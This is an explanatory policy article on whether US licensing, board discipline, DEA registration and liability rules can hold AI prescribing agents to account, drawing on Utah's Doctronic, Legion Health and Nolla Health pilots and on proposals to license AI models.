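# Can licences, discipline and other accountability rules for doctors govern AI that prescribes medicines?

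## How prescribers are held to account today

In the United States, prescribers are the people whom the law allows to order prescription medicines, meaning physicians and, in many states, nurse practitioners. They need a state licence, and a separate federal registration for drugs that people often misuse, such as opioids and sedatives. State boards can discipline prescribers, patients can sue them, and pharmacists can decline to fill their prescriptions.

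Lawmakers wrote these rules for human beings. A physician has a career that took about a decade to build and that a board can end, and a reputation that follows her between employers and states. She also has only one body, so her prescribing stops when a state takes away her licence. An *AI agent* has none of these. It is software built on an AI model that carries out a multi-step task and takes actions, here issuing a prescription, with little or no human direction. A company can run thousands of copies at once and can swap in a new version overnight. AI agents have begun to renew prescriptions in the United States, and in one state they have begun to propose first prescriptions. *Autonomous prescribing* is when an agent sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a clinician approving it first. Lawmakers have to decide which existing rules can govern autonomous prescribing, and whom those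 rules should bind.

The existing rules have four functions. *Standard setting* establishes what practitioners must be able to do before they start and how well they must work afterwards. *Deterrence* discourages misconduct by making practitioners expect a penalty. *Incapacitation* prevents further harm by removing a practitioner's power to practise. *Attribution* ties each act to someone who has to answer for it. One measure often has several functions. For example, suspending a physician keeps her away from patients and also gives her colleagues a reason to be careful. Applied to software, the same measure might have only one of those effects.

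An invented case shows how the rules apply to a person. Dr Hale is a family physician with her own small practice. For four years she has prescribed oxycodone every month to a few patients after a short phone call. She does not examine them, keeps thin notes, and does not check the state's database of controlled-drug prescriptions. She also prescribes some of them alprazolam, a sedative that raises the risk of a fatal overdose when taken with an opioid such as oxycodone. She is busy and careless, but she takes no bribes and does not sell drugs.

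### The state licence

Dr Hale could not write any of those prescriptions without a licence. *Licensure* is the rule that only people the state approves may practise a profession, within a stated scope. Each state sets its own terms through a medical board. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the boards' national association. According to its *About Physician Licensure*, every board requires a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college, and a pass in a national examination. Every board also requires at least one year of residency, the supervised work new doctors do after medical school, and some require two or three. Applicants must disclose health problems that could affect their work, malpractice settlements and criminal convictions. Board staff verify the degree and the training, search a national disciplinary database, and sometimes call the applicant in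 for an interview.

Most physicians sit the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. Students at American schools typically take Step 1 in the second year of medical school, Step 2 in the fourth year and Step 3 in the first year of residency, according to USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*. Graduates of osteopathic schools usually take a parallel examination. Many boards cap the number of attempts, and most set a time limit for the whole sequence so that a new doctor's knowledge is fairly recent. By the time Dr Hale received her full licence, examiners had tested her several times over some years, and senior doctors had watched her treat patients.

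A physician's licence covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", as FSMB puts it, and no state licenses physicians by specialty. Dr Hale may therefore treat chronic pain without a certificate in pain medicine. But hospitals often require specialty certification before they let a doctor work on their wards, and a board can discipline a doctor who practises outside her expertise and harms someone. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a narrower scope. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, says that what they may do depends partly on collaboration or supervision agreements.

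Physicians must also renew their licence every one or two years by showing that they have kept to acceptable standards of ethics and practice. Nearly all states also ask for proof of continuing education. A licence is valid only in the state that issued it. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement among many states, physicians with a clean disciplinary record can get licences in other states faster, but each state still issues its own licence and keeps the power to discipline.

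### Board discipline

A woman finds her brother unconscious and writes to the medical board about his doctor, Dr Hale. *Board discipline* is the reprimand, probation, restriction, suspension or revocation of a licence by a professional board, or by the state agency that the board advises. Anyone may complain, and boards also take reports from hospitals, other boards and government agencies. Complaints about prescribing are routine. The North Carolina Medical Board opened 3,938 cases in 2025, and substandard prescribing was the main allegation in 535 of them, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

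The details differ between states, but FSMB's *Information For Consumers* describes the usual process. Staff first check whether the state's Medical Practice Act, the statute that governs the profession, gives the board authority over the complaint. They then rank the case by the danger to patients. If the threat is imminent, the board can typically suspend the licence immediately and investigate afterwards. Otherwise Dr Hale keeps working while investigators contact people and facilities that may have information. She receives a letter that sets out the allegation and asks for her reply and records. The board may also ask an expert in her specialty for an opinion on the care.

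The expert measures her work against the *standard of care*, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonable practitioner in the same situation. Nobody needs to prove that she meant harm. FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists prescribing drugs "in excess or without legitimate reason" and inadequate record keeping among its examples of unprofessional conduct, so her thin notes could count against her even if every prescription was defensible.

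The board then chooses between an informal and a formal route. For a lesser lapse, it may send a letter of concern, call the physician in, or order an evaluation of her competence. These measures can stay private. New Hampshire's board, for example, neither reports a letter of concern to the national data bank nor tells the complainant about it, according to the state OPLC's *Board of Medicine Physician FAQs*. For a serious matter, the board files a formal complaint and sets a hearing date. Many physicians settle before that date, and the full board then votes on the settlement. Otherwise, the board holds a hearing that resembles a trial, with witnesses and evidence, and then decides whether the physician broke the Medical Practice Act.

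The procedure is this elaborate because courts have treated a licence as a property right, as the American Association for Physician Leadership explains. A state cannot take property without due process, which requires adequate notice and a fair hearing. Emergency suspension is the exception, and it lasts only while the investigation runs.

If the board finds a violation, it can choose from sanctions of varying severity. A reprimand is a formal warning. Probation means the board monitors the licence for a set period. A restriction removes part of the physician's practice, such as the right to prescribe. A suspension stops all practice for a time, and a revocation ends it in that state. The board can also levy a fine or order further training. Suppose it bars Dr Hale from prescribing opioids, puts her on probation for two years and sends her on a course in pain treatment. She keeps her practice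 and most of her income, and the board can tighten the terms if she commits another violation. She can also appeal to a state court, which will normally review the board's procedure and the evidence on file rather than retry the case.

The order then enters two national record systems. One is the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential clearinghouse created by Congress that hospitals, licensing boards and other eligible bodies consult when they hire or license someone. Under the rules in NPDB's *Chapter E*, state boards must report disciplinary actions to it within 30 days. Hospitals must also report certain actions that limit a doctor's privileges. NPDB instructs reporting bodies to file on time even if the doctor appeals. The entry is permanent unless the reporting body corrects or withdraws it, or NPDB does so after a dispute. The public cannot search NPDB but can look up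 a doctor's disciplinary history on DocInfo, a free service run by FSMB.

A principal aim of the Data Bank is to prevent incompetent practitioners from moving to another state without anyone there discovering their record. It requires reports even about practitioners who have died, because an impostor could take over a dead doctor's identity. FSMB's alert service is faster. Within 24 hours of one state disciplining a physician, it notifies the other states where she holds a licence, and their boards can open their own cases. Both systems depend on each file staying linked to one person.

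### DEA registration

Anyone who prescribes controlled drugs such as oxycodone needs federal permission as well as a state licence. The Controlled Substances Act, the federal statute on drugs with a potential for abuse, requires prescribers of these drugs to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and they can lose this *DEA registration*. Eligibility depends on state permission. The statute, as DEA quotes it, defines a practitioner as a physician or "other person" whom the state licenses or otherwise permits to handle controlled drugs in professional practice. If the applicant has the state's permission, the government must register them unless registration would be "inconsistent with the public interest".

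The same test governs revocation. DEA's *Administrative Actions* lists five grounds on which the agency may suspend or revoke a registration:

- the registrant materially falsified the application;
- a court convicted the registrant of a felony relating to controlled drugs;
- the registrant lost a state licence or registration and with it the state authority to handle controlled drugs, or a competent state authority recommended that loss;
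- the registrant committed acts that make the registration inconsistent with the public interest;
- the government excluded the registrant from Medicare or a state health care programme.

Dr Hale has no conviction and told no lies on her form, so her case falls under the public interest ground. For that ground, the statute directs DEA to consider five factors: any recommendation from the state board, the registrant's experience with controlled drugs, convictions under drug laws, compliance with those laws, and any other conduct that may threaten public health and safety. DEA held in its decision on the Colorado physician John Bender, in the Federal Register (2026), that one factor can be enough. It also held that misconduct "need not be intentional", since careless handling of controlled drugs also creates opportunities for abuse, so Dr Hale cannot defend herself by saying she was only careless.

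The case may start with prescribing data instead of a complaint. Investigators increasingly look for patterns in that data, such as a few patients on opioids and sedatives for years, and pay less attention to isolated prescriptions, according to DEA's *Diversion News January 2026*. DEA opens the formal case with an *order to show cause*, which sets out the allegations and calls on the registrant to explain why she should keep her registration. She has 30 days to request a hearing. She may also submit a corrective action plan, and DEA must then decide whether to drop the proceedings or defer them while she amends the plan.

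DEA can suspend the registration on the day it serves the order if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. Under the statute, there must be a "substantial likelihood" that someone will soon die, be seriously injured or abuse a controlled drug if the registration stays in force. The danger must also result from the registrant's failure to control the drugs or meet her legal duties.

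A case from Utah followed this course. On 28 May 2025 DEA issued an order to show cause and an immediate suspension against Jason VanShaar, a physician, and an investigator handed him the papers the next day. He did not ask for a hearing, which put him in default under DEA's rules and counted as an admission of the facts alleged. The decision in the Federal Register (2026) records at least 288 prescriptions for controlled drugs to four patients over about four years, without proper examinations or accurate records and often in dangerous combinations. An independent medical expert concluded that the prescriptions fell outside the standard of care in Utah. DEA revoked his registration and published the decision in January 2026. The record contained no disciplinary action against his state licence, which shows that federal registration and state licensing can operate separately.

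If Dr Hale had asked for a hearing, an administrative law judge would have taken the evidence and recommended an outcome, and the head of DEA would have decided. At such a hearing, the government must first prove that the doctor's registration conflicts with the public interest. The doctor must then show why the agency can trust her. According to the Bender decision in the Federal Register, DEA requires an "unequivocal acceptance of responsibility" and a convincing case that the misconduct will not happen again. It also weighs the doctor's candour, the gravity of the misconduct, and the need to deter both her and other registrants. Much of this is a judgement about character. Bender insisted throughout that his clinics had acted lawfully, and that counted heavily against him.

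DEA's regulations require an administrative law judge to preside over these hearings, but the agency was due to have none from 1 August 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Oyez, Oyez, Oyez! Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (2025). By June 2026 the agency was issuing hearing orders again, as its *Preliminary Order* (2026) on the rescheduling of marijuana shows, though that type of proceeding differs from a case against a physician.

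A registrant who loses can petition a federal court of appeals. The court accepts DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, but it can set aside a revocation that rests on a misreading of the rules. Judge Willett (2026) did so for a Louisiana pharmacy in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C. versus Drug Enforcement Administration*.

Many cases need no order because the registrant gives up the DEA registration. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2011), any signed statement that the registrant wishes to surrender it is enough, and the registration ends without a hearing as soon as any DEA employee receives the statement. A registration also ends automatically when the holder dies, stops practising or, for a company such as a pharmacy, legally ceases to exist. If investigators visit Dr Hale and she signs such a statement, she immediately loses the right to order oxycodone. She can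 still prescribe antibiotics because her state licence is unaffected until the board acts.

### Employers, courts and pharmacists

Suppose Dr Hale worked for an online clinic whose investors wanted more prescriptions per hour. In many states she would be covered by the *corporate practice ban*, which stops companies not owned by clinicians from practising medicine or controlling clinical judgement. The company could not hold a medical licence in her place, and it could not lawfully tell her which patients should get opioids. The ban's scope varies by state, and regulators are still considering the issue. Chaudhry, the president of the FSMB, reports in *Advancing Medical Regulation* that an FSMB working group recently examined corporate practice as one of the pressures on doctors' decisions.

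*Malpractice liability* lets an injured patient sue for money. If the unconscious man survives with brain damage and sues, he must prove that Dr Hale owed him a duty as his doctor, that she fell below the standard of care, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. Her employer, if she had one, would usually be liable as well. The court takes no action against her licence. An insurer normally pays, and FSMB cautions that insurers sometimes settle under the policy's terms without consulting the doctor or establishing fault. A payment still goes on her record at the Data Bank, and in some states a certain number of settlements within a given period triggers a board investigation.

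The pharmacist is the last person who can stop the drug from reaching the patient. The federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR) makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing but places a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills the order. The pharmacist looks for red flags, such as an opioid together with a sedative, two drugs with the same effect, or a patient who pays cash for the controlled drugs only. She can phone Dr Hale, write down the explanation, or refuse to fill the prescription.

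Courts and DEA disagree about how far this duty goes. DEA has long held that a pharmacist breaks the rule if she knew, or had reason to know, that a prescription had no legitimate medical purpose. In the Louisiana case, Willett rejected that reading, writing for the court that the regulation makes a pharmacist liable only if she knowingly fills a prescription that was invalid when the doctor issued it. DEA had not examined whether the prescriptions were invalid when issued, so the court threw out the revocation and sent the case back. The ruling is binding in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, so in at least those states this regulation puts more of the responsibility on the prescriber.

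### Which mechanism serves which function

Every sanction described so far can only be imposed on a person, and federal drug law has rules that identify who that is. Under the regulation at eCFR, a controlled-drug prescription is valid only if an "individual practitioner" issued it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a secretary or other agent to prepare the document, but the practitioner who signs it is responsible for its defects. Even when hospital doctors prescribe under the hospital's own registration, the hospital must give each of them a separate code. The name on the prescription therefore identifies the *prescriber of record*, the licensed person under whose name and identifier it is issued.

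In the Bender case, a machine took over part of the work of dispensing. Bender's clinics had a vending machine that released medicines to patients who typed in a name and a date of birth, and unlicensed staff handed out what the machine could not hold. Together they filled thousands of controlled-drug prescriptions. DEA revoked his registration because only a pharmacist may fill such a prescription. It added in the Federal Register that he had wrongly delegated responsibility for proper dispensing to an unlicensed employee "and/or a machine". The case concerned dispensing, and the machine made no clinical decisions, so it does not decide how DEA would treat an AI agent that prescribes. It does show that DEA expects a licensed professional to be responsible for each step.

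The table sets each mechanism against the four functions.

| Mechanism | Standard setting | Deterrence | Incapacitation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State licence | Degree, examinations, supervised training, renewal | Gives the holder something costly to lose | Keeps unqualified people out | Puts every practitioner on a public register |
| Board discipline | Applies the standard of care case by case | Reprimand, fine, probation, public record | Restriction, suspension, revocation | Holds one licence holder responsible for the conduct |
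| National Practitioner Data Bank | None | Permanent record that boards and hospitals consult | Helps other states and employers to shut out a dangerous practitioner | Ties all reports to one person |
| DEA registration | Legitimate medical purpose, proper records | Threat of losing the power to prescribe controlled drugs | Immediate suspension, revocation, surrender | Ties each controlled-drug prescription to a registrant |
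| Corporate practice ban | None directly | Legal risk for companies that steer clinical decisions | Bars companies from practising medicine | Keeps clinical decisions with a licensed person |
| Malpractice liability | Courts apply the standard of care after an injury | Damages, higher premiums, a Data Bank entry | None | Names a defendant, often with the employer |
| Pharmacist's duty | Checks for red flags before filling | Penalties for knowingly filling an invalid prescription | Stops single prescriptions, not the prescriber | Adds a second answerable professional |

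## What Utah's AI prescribing pilots do and what they have shown

In January 2026 Utah launched the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI agent take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic is both the agent's *developer*, which builds the system, and its *operator*, which offers it to patients. Supporters and critics of AI prescribing both cite this pilot, but the results published so far cover only renewals that a doctor checked before they reached a pharmacy.

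### The sandbox law

Utah allowed the AI prescribing pilots through a *regulatory sandbox*, without changing its licensing statutes. In a sandbox, a state relaxes named rules for one company for a limited time, on conditions and under supervision. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, and let it run the sandbox. Under the *Utah Code*, the AI office, the company and the agency that already regulates the field all sign a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. In medicine that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which enforces the state's licensing rules. The AI office cannot grant an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

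The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* lists five points on which the office must be satisfied before it signs an agreement with a company. The company needs the technical skill to run the product, enough money to meet its obligations, and a workable plan to monitor and reduce risks. The likely benefits to consumers must outweigh the risks, and the size and length of the test must match those risks. The agreement's first term can last up to 12 months. The law allows two extensions of 12 months each, but Doctronic's contract provides for only one.

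The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in the agreement. Dr Hale is much better protected, because her board must normally give her notice and a hearing before it takes away her licence.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its contract with Doctronic as the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties had signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, DOPL agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, against the AI's renewals. The contract also exempts the system from some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must instead log every decision point in the system for others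 to review. All other law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. The contract waives no federal rule, so it cannot settle whether federal law permits the pilot.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. On Doctronic's website, he confirms that he is in the state and submits a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The contract requires an outside identity service to verify him, which stops people from collecting extra refills through several accounts. Doctronic must also tell him that he is using AI, how it will use his data, and where he can complain.

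He then photographs his pill bottle or its label. Image recognition software reads the drug, dose and patient's name, and matches the name to his identity. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

If the records match, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests he was due to have. The system checks his answers against clinical guidelines and, if a renewal looks appropriate, authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change the dose or start a new drug. If the case is complex or the answers conflict, it refers him to a doctor, and he can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist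 can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

The main weakness is that the system lacks some clinical information. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) points out that doctors often approve refills with little review, and that a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records without the prescriber's approval. But it accepts that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

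The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth visit, and that it write down the reason if they declined. The office decided that requiring one or the other for every patient would shut out too many people, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

### Three phases and a moving threshold

The contract reduces the doctor's role in three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. Autonomous prescribing starts in phase two, when the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, physicians review a sample of 5–10% each month. For each phase, the contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but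 sets no score the company must reach.

The state later changed the threshold for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the threshold used to be 250 prescriptions across the whole pilot. Now each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move. News reports had described a per-group threshold since January, when Fortune wrote that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category.

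The change matters because under the old rule all 250 clean cases could have been for blood pressure drugs, and the system could then have renewed antidepressants and blood thinners without a doctor's approval. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, doctors must check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list moves to phase two, and rarely requested drugs will stay under supervision the longest.

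The list originally included 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes controlled drugs, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

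Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns about several drugs on the list. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra safeguards for some of those that remained. Patients on blood thinners, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, have current laboratory values on file and see a doctor at about day 90. The office also wrote in the memorandum that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which appears to conflict with requiring current laboratory values for patients on blood thinners.

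Doctronic reports to the AI office every month. It must give the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, any harm to a patient that it learns of, and a random sample of redacted cases.

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The office's FAQ, which already covers pilots announced that month, says the office has yet to decide on any continuation. It reports neither an extension nor a move to phase two. In July, Perrone (2026) wrote in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

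### The first five months

Doctronic came to Utah with evidence from urgent care rather than refills. Its scientists had compared the system with doctors on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, according to the proposal attached to the contract. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

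In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarise it. Neither gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the remaining 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9% and usually approved the renewal, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. Physicians judged 69% of the referrals justified and 31% overly cautious.

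For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physicians decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First reviewer approved | 655 |
| | Only the second reviewer approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Referred to a doctor (280) | Referral justified | 193 |
| | Referral overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure somewhat overstates how well the system performed. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but could not catch a renewal that the first physician had wrongly approved.

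The AI office welcomed the excess caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that once a state or hospital has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to alter it substantially with less scrutiny than the tool first faced.

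No serious safety incident was known after about three months of Doctronic's pilot, according to a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When physicians and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

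These results show that Doctronic's physicians usually reached the same decision as the AI when they reviewed the information it had gathered. They do not show whether that information was complete. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the reviewer could both miss it. The clean safety record also can't be credited to the AI alone, because a doctor approved every renewal before it went out.

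The reviewers also worked for the company, and people who see a machine's answer first may be more inclined to agree with it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the AI office that pressure to work quickly can reduce a doctor's supervision to "rubber-stamp approval". The office has started an independent review, which can test the company's figures. But only phase two can show how the agent performs when no doctor approves its renewals first.

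### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and assess whether the medicine still works. Without those checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it.

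The letter and the state's reply are both dated April, although Perrone's report dates the letter to March. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, had explained the pilot at a board meeting in March.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of DOPL and the AI office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that it already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still checking every renewal. They reminded the board that it serves "in an advisory capacity" and complained that such letters should result from public meetings.

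For phase one, this reply addresses the board's fear of refills without a doctor's assessment, but phases two and three would allow such refills. The exchange also showed that the board has little formal power here, since it can recommend that DOPL stop a pilot but cannot stop one itself.

Relations have since improved. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 18 June Jonathan Olsen, a physician on the board, suggested a working group with the AI office. An FSMB representative told the meeting that FSMB's guidance treats AI as a tool that assists clinicians and does not cover autonomous use. The AI office asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

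The board now has an AI working group that meets the office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. The office has also said outside evaluators will vet new proposals. Doctors outside the board remain worried. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health

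Utah has since approved other companies, including Legion Health. Legion's system renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Three more pilots followed in October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI handles refills under the same general rules as Doctronic and Legion. Expect Fitness offers physical therapy and does not prescribe. Unlike the others, Nolla Health's system can propose a patient's first prescription, for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah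 Health, have also joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Nolla's system diagnoses mild acne and recommends topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

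The pilots set different conditions for reducing that review:

| Pilot | Review before sending | Review after sending | Score needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician, first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | None in the contract |
| Legion Health | One physician, first 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then monthly random samples | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
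| Nolla Health | Two physicians, every prescription in the first stage | Weekly review, then at least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stop |

Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of the score that Legion must reach, and its 97% would also be too low. Nolla must meet a lower standard than Legion, although starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one. The state has offset some of that risk with a second reviewer and a short list of mild medicines.

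### Whose name is on the prescription

None of these agreements gives the software a licence. Every prescription goes out under the licence and National Provider Identifier of a physician, who is the prescriber of record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". Bressman disagrees. He told Perrone that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that".

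The office's description fits phase one well, because a physician approves each renewal. It fits phase two less well, because the AI decides whether a patient meets the protocol that physicians set, and the prescription still carries a physician's name.

In the Doctronic contract, DOPL promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI, provided that the physician's only role is to be the named prescriber and he or she has no direct contact with the patient. As worded, the contract ties each renewal to a physician but commits the state not to use its main sanction against that physician. The office's FAQ, by contrast, says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

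Patients can still sue, whether or not the named physician should pay. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The office's FAQ now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

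## The case for licensing AI prescribers

Some health policy scholars and one think tank would go further than Utah and license the AI itself, but they disagree about who should hold the licence. The scholars would issue it to a developer for its model, while the think tank would issue it to a company for its service. A bill in Congress would count certain AI systems as practitioners without issuing a licence.

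### Why a model resembles a practitioner

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as "software as a medical device". Most do one narrow job, such as sorting lung lesions by risk. A reviewer can test such a tool on scans with known diagnoses and expect it to do the same job next year.

A general-purpose language model can read a laboratory report, work out a dose and advise the patient about diet in one conversation. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why device rules fit such a model badly. Developers update it often, so a single review is soon out of date. Nobody can list all its uses on a label in advance. One company may build the foundation model, another fine-tune it and a third add plug-ins, so it is unclear which manufacturer is responsible for the result.

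Licensing already governs people, whose abilities are broad and change over time. Dr Hale's licence covers the whole of medicine rather than a list of tasks, and her board can intervene for as long as she holds it. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) adds that generative models are probabilistic, so they can make mistakes much like a clinician's, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement.

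The case for licensing is strongest for monitoring AI prescribers after their release. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) cites an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices are reported. If an AI wrongly renews a patient's blood pressure drug, the patient may not notice, or may blame the illness for any harm. A licensing scheme could retest the model every year whether or not anyone complained. That would be stricter than the usual rule for physicians, who renew their licences mainly through continuing education.

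Supporters also point to the shortage of doctors. Alon Bergman, a health policy scholar, told Penn LDI that AI assisting doctors can only stretch a region's existing supply. In his view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity, and those systems most need a licence.

The comparison with doctors fits some products better than others. Doctronic's system renews drugs from a fixed list and cannot change a dose, so it resembles a narrow device at least as much as a doctor. An agent that diagnosed new illnesses and chose among treatments would be more like a doctor. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, accepts that refills carry less risk than diagnosis, but argues that the authority to prescribe is the threshold that matters, because until now it has required years of education, supervised training, testing and a licence.

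### A licence for the model

The main scholarly proposal comes from Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. They concede that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch", and base their approach on professions that work under supervision, such as physician assistants.

Suppose a developer wants its model to manage high blood pressure. Under the proposal, the developer applies for a core licence for the base model and defines the competencies the model needs. The model then takes "AI national board examinations" in those competencies. If it passes, it enters a supervised pilot, or AI "residency", at health systems nationally accredited for this work.

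The licence sets out which functions the model may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and includes guidance for clinicians on overseeing each function. It might let the model renew a drug for adults with stable blood pressure but require a doctor's approval to start one. Each hospital then decides which of these functions to allow. A table in the proposal published by Penn LDI assigns this decision to the hospital's AI governance committee, which also monitors results and can switch the model off.

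Every year the model takes an updated set of tests, and the licensing board reviews its clinical performance. New disciplinary bodies called digital boards handle complaints. They can put a model on probation, require a software patch or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke the licence. A public database lists the disciplined models and the plans to correct them. Most of the sanctions imposed on Dr Hale have an equivalent here, and the patch corresponds to her course in pain treatment. Liability would shift from clinicians and institutions towards developers as a model gained autonomy.

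The hospital committee is a useful second check because it does not work for the developer. A service that patients use directly, like Doctronic's, has no such committee and would need another independent check.

Bressman and his co-authors also leave open who would run the scheme. Ideally, they say, a new federal digital licensing board would oversee it. But the FDA could keep assessing products before release, which would spare developers 50 separate state applications. State medical boards could then handle discipline, while a federal body kept the standards consistent. Bressman told Medscape, in an article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), that many details remain to be worked out. He considers stronger oversight after release perhaps the most important part, and does not think the FDA is strong in that area.

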